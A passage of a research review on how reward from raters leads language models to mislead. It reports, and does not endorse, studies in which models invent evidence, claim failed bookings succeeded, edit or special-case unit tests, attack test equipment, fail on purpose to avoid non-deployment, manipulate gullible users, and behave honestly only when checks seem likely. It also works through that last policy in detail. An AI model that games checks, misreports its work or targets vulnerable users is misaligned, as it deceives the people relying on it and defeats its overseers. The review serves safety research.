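Correctness barely improved in any setting. In the first, evaluators judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time. False positive rates rose even though they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its errors had become more convincing. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs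 and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the errors became convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while later ones supported its case better. When it argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, for example, it invented statistics on the economic benefits, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice.

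After training, the programs were harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. These programs also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

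Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe on the model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance, perhaps because the model did not represent its wrong answers as wrong.

In a control experiment, the reward depended on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. On the question task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", because the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanation. The choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore made the errors in the main experiment convincing.

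### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first tried to build on the experiment. Using the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model, they reproduced its pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Even the original starting model answered "B" 88.5 percent of the time. These results made them suspicious, so they read the code closely.

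Each passage was cut to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer for 86 to 88 percent of questions. An honest model that guessed on these questions and answered the rest correctly would be right only about 56 or 57 percent of the time.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check it against the text. The model could therefore do little to become more accurate, and the reward model could hardly have detected the improvement anyway. In terms of the earlier calculation of when honesty earns more, raters accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so a more convincing argument was almost the only way to raise the score.

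Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. The original Llama 2 model could not process passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also had it reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it.

To find out how much of this came from the passages, they restored the cuts but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original.

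| Run on the question task | Passage shown to the model | Basis of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First 482 tokens | Argument, judged without the passage | About 52% to about 50% |
| Original control | Probably the same | Correct answer | Rose |
| Repaired | All of it | Argument, judged with the passage | 49% to 72% |
| Repaired, with cuts restored | First part | Argument, judged without the passage | Stayed near 50% |

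The last two rows differ only in whether the passages were missing, so the passages account for nearly all of the gain. Their absence does not explain the original fall in accuracy, which did not recur when the passages were removed again. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking they had reproduced, but they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and that did not happen in this last run. Either the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but the researchers did not test these separately.

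That fall matters little, however, because it was only about two percentage points, and a model that has to guess between two options will score around 50 percent whatever else it learns. The original claim was that people accept more of the model's errors after training. That can happen without any change in accuracy if the model learns to argue more persuasively. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so their experiment can't show whether it did. The repaired model was still wrong on 28 percent of questions, and nobody measured how many of those errors a person would have accepted.

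### How much of the original result survives

The re-examination covers one setting out of three. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other version of the question task, but they see no reason why it would avoid the same problem, since its reward model never saw the passages either. Their repair also gave the reward model help that ordinary raters don't have. The model's new instructions described a system that marks which quotations match the passage word for word.

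The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The starting model solved about 35 percent of the problems when they tested it, so it could sometimes write correct programs. But any program that passed the two easiest tests earned the full reward, even if it was wrong. Approval rose by 14.3 points with little gain in correctness.

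Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Real raters can't check a long article in the time they have, and the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the text either. They added that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs. They never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, so they still regard the behavior as unintended.

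Chandna and colleagues reply that judges in the debate experiments had other help, such as software that confirmed which quotations were genuine. They also object that the original paper describes its training as standard and never mentions these choices. An appendix to the original paper does omit the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw part of the passage, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

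The defense works better for the reward model than for the trained model. It is realistic for a rater not to have read the whole source, and this is the usual reason for worrying about persuasion. But the worry is about a model that knows more than its raters. A model that has read a tenth of the passage usually doesn't know the answer, and its wrong choices are guesses supported by persuasive arguments.

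The two studies suggest that training teaches a model to be accurate when it can work out the answer and the reward depends on getting it right. In the repaired run, the model could have learned to argue better for wrong answers, but it learned to answer correctly. The original control also supports this. Its description mentions no change to the passages, so they may still have been cut. If they were, changing the reward alone raised accuracy a little.

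The original experiment showed that persuasion learned from a reward model can work on people. The human evaluators had the passage, which the reward model did not, and they still accepted more wrong answers. On the question task, neither team tested the combination that matters most for supervising capable AI, in which the model has read the whole passage and the rater has not.

### A shopping assistant that knows the answer

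*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied that combination in a simulated shop. An AI assistant had a list of each product's features, while the shopper could see only the prices and had to ask about the rest. The researchers tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

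In each scenario, the shopper wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support in a phone. The assistant had a product list in which the researchers either marked the cheapest product as having the feature, marked it as lacking the feature, or left the entry blank. They then counted how often the assistant told the shopper that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list stated | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
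|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3. If the three cases are equally common, its statements matched its information 71 percent of the time before training and 44 percent after. A developer who tested it only on products that had the feature would have seen an improvement.

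In the third case, the truth was in the assistant's instructions, so finding it took no work. Training did not reward telling the truth, because a "no" disappoints a shopper who can't yet discover that a "yes" is false. When the list was blank, the assistant could honestly have said it didn't know, but that answer disappoints too. More than 80 percent of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent.

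Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts. They put questions to it in multiple-choice form, took the probability it gave to each statement as its belief p, and compared this with whether it asserted the statement to the shopper, coded as y = 1 or 0. Their index of indifference to truth is

1 − |correlation between p and y|.

A score near 1 means the model's claims are only weakly correlated with its beliefs. A model scores near 0 if it is honest or if it always asserts the opposite of what it believes, and the sign of the correlation distinguishes the two. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly kept its beliefs about the facts but became less committed to reporting them.

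This is the clearest case so far of training leading a model to contradict accurate information it had. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to simulate its raters, because a model could follow a simple rule like "say that the product has the feature" without working out what anyone believes. The trained assistant was not following only that rule, since it still claimed the feature less often when it had information that the product lacked it, but much of the change could come from a general habit of giving good news.

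A count of false statements would miss some of the damage. The trained assistant did more of what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which is misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering became 57.8 percent more frequent in the shop, and the estimated loss it caused the shopper rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. Vague qualifiers such as "may help" had a small harmful effect before training and no detectable one afterwards.

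The shop was designed around one conflict between truth and satisfaction, and the effects were smaller elsewhere. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, empty rhetoric, paltering, vague qualifiers and unsupported claims each rose by roughly 8 to 10 percent. The results also depend on another AI model's classifications of what the assistants said. These usually matched the majority view of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another.

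### Competing for an audience

When a shopper asks about one feature, the assistant has to address it, but in many other settings a model can win approval by choosing which truths to tell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each prompt contained the facts, in the form of a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and an instruction to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and picked one without seeing the source text.

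One training method fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. A second did the same and also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The table gives results for the second method. GPT-4o checked the messages against the sources.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
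| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

The paper's summary reports these changes in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. It also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in election disinformation, though these are results from different models. For sales, Qwen's increase is about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024.

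The truth was available here in every case, and a false detail carried no penalty because the audience could not check it. Yet at least nine messages in ten contained no falsehood that the checker detected, and in one of the six cases training made falsehoods rarer while the model won more often. Honest persuasion evidently worked too, since people who compared Llama's sales pitches chose the trained version 56.2 percent of the time, although the share of misleading pitches had risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

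The extra falsehoods are too few to explain most of the success. Even if each of Qwen's additional false posts on social media won a contest it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, together they would account for about 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. The rest must come from something else, such as a livelier style or a better choice of facts, unless the checker missed a great many falsehoods. In sales, Qwen's falsehoods increased but it hardly won more often, so they do not seem to have helped it win.

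El and Zou's two methods also offer a rough test of whether learning to predict an audience makes a model less truthful. Adding the prediction task to training on winning messages increased the number of false claims in three of the six cases, reduced it in two and left it unchanged in one. A model that has learned what its audience will think can apparently use that knowledge to present true things well.

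### Persuading voters with more claims

In the largest study of persuasion and accuracy, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then used AI fact-checkers, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

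In one method for making models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n sampling). Among open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points, from a reported baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. These results show the effect of selecting replies for persuasion, but not what a model would learn through gradient descent.

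The researchers also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models measurably more persuasive. Selecting for predicted persuasiveness, by contrast, lowered accuracy.

A simple instruction had a larger effect than either method. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models became more persuasive than under any of the other seven instructions. But the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent, while the number of claims it made per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to over 25. At these rates, a conversation with 25 claims contains roughly 15 accurate ones and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 in a conversation with 10 claims.

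Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of persuasion, not its cause.

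It is harder to tell here than in the shop whether the truth was available. Many of the positions were matters of opinion, and the model had to argue for whichever side it was given. Individual claims could still be true or false, and a model could have used only those it was confident in. But a model has a limited stock of facts that support a given position, and after using them all it can add claims only by guessing or inventing. True claims seem to have earned about as much reward as false ones, so a model with enough facts would lose nothing by sticking to them. If it ran short, though, stopping there would make it less persuasive and lower its reward, which counted changes of mind and included no penalty for errors.

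## What models do when they cannot find the correct answer

Models often cannot find the correct answer, because information is missing, the problem is too hard or the task contradicts itself. Under the honest policy, a model can report this or give a best guess and state how uncertain it is, while under the rater-pleasing policy it fakes an answer or claims to have finished the work. In the disputed experiment with truncated passages, the model usually lacked the text it needed and had to choose an answer anyway.

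### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than admitting ignorance however small p is. For example, guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

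A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points.

| Confidence | Average score without a penalty | Average score with t = 0.75 | Better choice with t = 0.75 |
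|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this rule for mainstream tests. (They print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) They want each question's instructions to state t, so that a model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. Researchers could then vary t and check whether the model's error rate changes as it should.

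This rule rewards a model for staying silent when unsure, but not for saying how sure it is. Developers can reward that by scoring the model's stated probability q that its answer is right. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. A model that is 60 percent sure gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it says so, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

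Human raters often can't apply either rule, because they don't know which answers are wrong. Training then favors admitting ignorance only if raters accept "I don't know" more often than a persuasive wrong answer. In the invented figures for medical advice, raters accepted persuasive wrong answers 85 percent of the time, so they would have to accept "I don't know" more often than that.

### Hallucination as rewarded guessing

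Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes hallucinations likely, and that the way tests are usually scored helps them persist through later training.

Their proof treats the language model as a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half chosen at random from E possible errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that

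rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid replies and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time and δ is zero, the model gives a false date at least 19 percent of the time.

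Pretraining trains a model to match the distribution of its text, which tends to keep δ small. For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is close to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but that would lower its test scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a language model to grade replies on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains errors.

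OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety tests, shows how much the choice of scoring matters. It compares two small reasoning models, both without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The scores below are per 100 questions, with the penalties applied to its results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with t = 0.5 | Score with t = 0.75 |
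|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model scores higher when only accuracy is counted, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Developers can train a model to abstain, as the newer one does, if they accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

When a test compares answers with the truth, the best guess is the answer the model considers most likely to be right, which is not necessarily the one that would please raters. In the example of the bridge that opened in 1932, the model would still say 1931, but without mentioning its doubts. Human ratings could also move its answer to 1935, the year the raters mistakenly believe is correct.

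*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this account from benchmarks to reward models, which learn from people who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) distinguishes a model's calibration from what it tells its users. A model that is 70 percent sure of each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but it still misleads people if it states all 50 as plain facts. DeVilling's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

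*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats training on human approval as a separate, complementary cause of hallucination. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include abstentions.

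### Tests that contradict the task

Faking is easier to identify on a task that has no legitimate solution, because a wrong answer to a factual question could be an honest mistake. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects. They had a language model alter the unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected results, so that the tests contradicted the written specification.

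In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed a single expected result. If the specification implied that f(2) equals 4, a test might require 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so no ordinary function could pass both. They instructed models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had cheated. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that either the original solution or an empty one could pass.

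GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second. Models also returned objects designed to test as equal to any value.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on these rates.

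| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
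| Option to flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Allowing several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average rate of cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent and the rate of legitimate solutions on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

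GPT-5 could evidently detect many of the contradictions, since it stopped and flagged them when it had a way to do so. Its cheating therefore reflected what it treated as the goal more than a failure to detect them. But these experiments changed only prompts and tools, so they don't establish which policy training favors. A pass also doesn't prove deception, because a model can edit a test against its instructions and accurately report the edit.

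To penalize this cheating in training, developers would have to detect it. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. Training that relied on such a monitor would still reward many fake solutions.

### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI tests more directly whether its models misreport what they did. While training GPT-5's reasoning version, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed hardware or network access that the model did not have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question referred to. It then measured how often the model responded deceptively in similar situations.

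| Test | Deceptive responses from o3 | Deceptive responses from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a chart, with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are underspecified, rest on false premises or have no answer. The abstention rate on these questions rose from 44 to 53 percent. The training tasks closely resembled the three tests in the table, so the model may have learned to recognize missing images and broken tools better than it learned to admit failure in general. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding admissions.

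A later model partly reversed this progress. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the image was missing. When a coding task did not match the software it was supposed to change, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

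The newest results show a large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when its search tool was unavailable, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and that it misrepresented its coding work four times as often. On slightly updated versions of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly 16 and nearly 8 times those of GPT-6 Sol, another new model.

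OpenAI also selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Some of these problems may have been impossible. OpenAI placed a second flag in the equipment running the test, which a model could get only by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4 percent of cases, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3 percent of the time, so it nearly always finished without a flag. OpenAI had penalized cheating on other tasks in training but had not trained Astra on this set-up, so the result is some evidence that the effect of that training generalized.

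OpenAI cautions that this test covers only two planted targets, and that models sometimes recognize tests. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83 percent of cases, compared with 2.56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This awareness does not explain all of the GPT-6 family's improvement. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of three models showed such awareness, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37 percent fewer serious flags for misaligned behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol.

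### Learning to claim success

Training can also teach models to hide failure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained language models on four games with loopholes. In one, the model answered a question and then reported whether its answer was correct. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that when audits were rare, models learned to claim their answers were correct whether or not they were.

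A simple calculation shows why the frequency of audits matters. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 point, an admission of failure earns 0, and an audit that exposes a false claim costs k points. If audits cover a share a of answers, a model that knows it is wrong gains by claiming success whenever

(1 − a) − a × k > 0, or a < 1 / (1 + k).

With a 3-point penalty, developers have to audit at least a quarter of the answers. If they can audit only a tenth, the penalty has to be at least 9 points.

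Overclaiming doesn't require a model of the rater, because "my answer is correct" works every time. Models also often write this before any training on human ratings. In the toy models of reinforcement learning, rare answers became more common only slowly, even when they earned the highest reward, but claims of success are already common and so avoid this delay. This fits IBM Research's account, in which the models found the trick by chance, received a reward and then repeated it more often.

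In some of the games, the model's ordinary performance held steady or improved while use of the loophole spread, so a developer who tracked only performance could have missed the problem. IBM Research describes the learned tricks as general skills that carry over to new tasks, though according to the study's more cautious abstract, they transfer "in structured but limited ways". In several cases, the tricks lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them by imitating another model.

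### Rewarding admissions separately

Someone who asks for a working program doesn't want to reward an admission of failure as highly as a program that works. But if an admission earns less reward than a successful fake, training encourages faking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this conflict. After giving its main answer, the model is asked for a second output, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive another for admitting that it cheated.

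*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why confessing truthfully might be easier for a model than lying. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so its expected reward is higher if it cheats. Suppose it could also fool the judge of its confession half the time. If the judge would accept an honest confession more often than that, the model's expected reward for the confession is higher if it tells the truth. The judge seems likely to accept an honest confession that often, because the model only has to point to the line of code where it cheated.

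Confessions also make the judge's work easier. To assess the main answer, the judge has to search for any possible flaw, but when the model confesses a flaw, the judge needs to check only that one. This is a version of the argument that honesty takes less computation, and it is more likely to hold here than in the vault example. A reporter may have to translate alien concepts to say where the diamond is, but a model that deliberately rigged a test already has what it needs to describe the trick.

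OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. As worded, this figure is a share of all responses, not of the violations. If, for example, the model broke instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

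A more revealing experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The tasks set an exact number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were supposed to have 12 words, whatever their real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the main answers. The model could have learned to lie to the same judge in its confessions, but they became more accurate, and eventually it admitted its violations almost every time.

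But these violations were easy to verify once the model had pointed them out. A judge of medical advice may not be able to tell an honest "I was confident in this" from a false one, in which case the model could get as much reward for denial as for admission. The experiments were also small, and OpenAI calls it a key assumption that a true account is easier to produce than a convincing false one.

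Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to state that its actions had made it fail an objective. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. This gave it a reason to fail on purpose, and the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them.

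Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore works best on answers the model faked deliberately and can do little about hallucinations it takes to be true. It would also miss misconceptions the model had absorbed from its raters. Confession training makes cheating easier for developers to find, but it does not remove the incentive to cheat in the main answer, because cheating there gets the same reward as before.

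### More capable models and harder tasks

On a fixed test, a more capable model has fewer chances to fake an answer. Suppose a model fakes an answer half the time when it can't find the correct one. If it solves 60 percent of 1,000 tasks, it fakes 200 answers, and a successor that solves 95 percent fakes only 25. But people then give the successor harder tasks. If it solves only 60 percent of 1,000 harder tasks, it fakes 200 answers again, unless training has also changed what it does when it fails.

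Tests with missing images or contradictory requirements remove this effect, because even the most capable model cannot see a deleted image or meet requirements that conflict. On these tests, greater capability alone has not made models more honest. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The sharp falls in deception that OpenAI reports came after it started to reward admissions and penalize cheating.

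*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. A model needs this ability to admit failure at the right time, but it could equally use it to decide when to fake an answer.

Admissions of failure are also harder to reward on harder tasks. When developers have deleted an image that a task requires, they know the model can't do it and can safely reward it for saying so. On a problem that nobody has solved, they can't tell whether a model that says "I can't do this" reached its limit or stopped trying, so rewarding the admission could teach it to give up early.

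## Generalization from checked to unchecked questions

Developers often can't verify answers or admissions of failure on hard questions, so they train on questions they can check and hope the model behaves the same way on the rest. Honesty might carry over to the unchecked questions, but training could also produce a conditional policy that is truthful where raters can check and persuasive where they can't. In the formal models, the conditional policy was the best one under a weak KL penalty, though training may not find it.

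### What a conditional policy earns and costs

Suppose raters can check 80 of every 100 questions. On these, they accept 95 percent of an honest model's answers but only 35 percent of answers written purely to persuade. On the 20 questions they can't check, they accept 70 percent of the honest answers, some of which admit doubt, and 85 percent of the persuasive ones.

| Policy | Accepted out of 80 checked | Accepted out of 20 unchecked | Total |
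|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Always persuasive | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| Conditional, always recognizes a check | 76 | 17 | 93 |
| Conditional, recognizes a check 90% of the time | 71.2 | 16.7 | 87.9 |

If the conditional policy always detects the kind of question correctly, it scores at least as well as either of the others, because it answers each kind in whichever way scores better. A policy that predicted its raters perfectly would give much the same answers, but the conditional policy can do this without predicting raters. It needs only an honest way of answering, a persuasive one, and a way to detect which kind of question it has been given.

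These parts take extra bits to describe, and detection errors reduce the reward. In the last row, the model mistakes 8 of the 80 checked questions for unchecked ones and loses more reward on them than it gains on the rest. Its detector has to be right about 94 percent of the time for the model to earn more reward than an honest one. If raters could check only half the questions, 80 percent accuracy would be enough.

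A cautious model can profit from a much worse detector. If p is the chance that raters will check an answer, persuasion earns more when

(1 − p) × 0.15 > p × 0.60, or p < 0.2.

If a model accurately estimates the chance that a rater will check its answer, and persuades instead of answering honestly only when that chance is below 20 percent, it gets at least as much reward on average as an honest model. It may be able to estimate the chance well enough from the subject alone, since raters can check arithmetic far more often than career advice.

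Testing the model on more questions like the 80 would not expose the policy, because it answers those as an honest model would. Developers would need questions that they know the answers to but that look unchecked to the model.

### Singling out gullible users

Training can find a policy of this kind when the cue is easy to read. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they picked out the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then trained the model to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst.

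At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. In one scenario, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating to an honest report of the error. The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it almost always behaved well in this scenario. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that their failed bookings had gone through.

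The researchers then mixed the two kinds of user in a scenario resembling therapy. Only the gullible users rated the model highly for encouraging harmful wishes, and a note in the model's memory described each user's character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to manipulate them and to treat everyone else properly. In one example, a chef had yelled at an assistant over a minor mistake and then snapped at his wife. When the note described him as independent, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger, but when it described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and to blame.

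Two percent can be enough because the model can learn from the note which kind of user it has, and the best-rated reply to a gullible user doesn't depend on how many other users there are. In further tests, half the users were gullible and the cues were weaker. The model could still learn to target users by an arbitrary trait, by subtle differences in their first message, or by how they responded to its first reply, though in some of these tests it was slightly worse at telling them apart.

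Two attempts to prevent this partly backfired. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the model then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings. When a user worried that subtitles at a film festival might be tiring, it agreed and suggested trying a short film before buying a pass. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model could still become consistently harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

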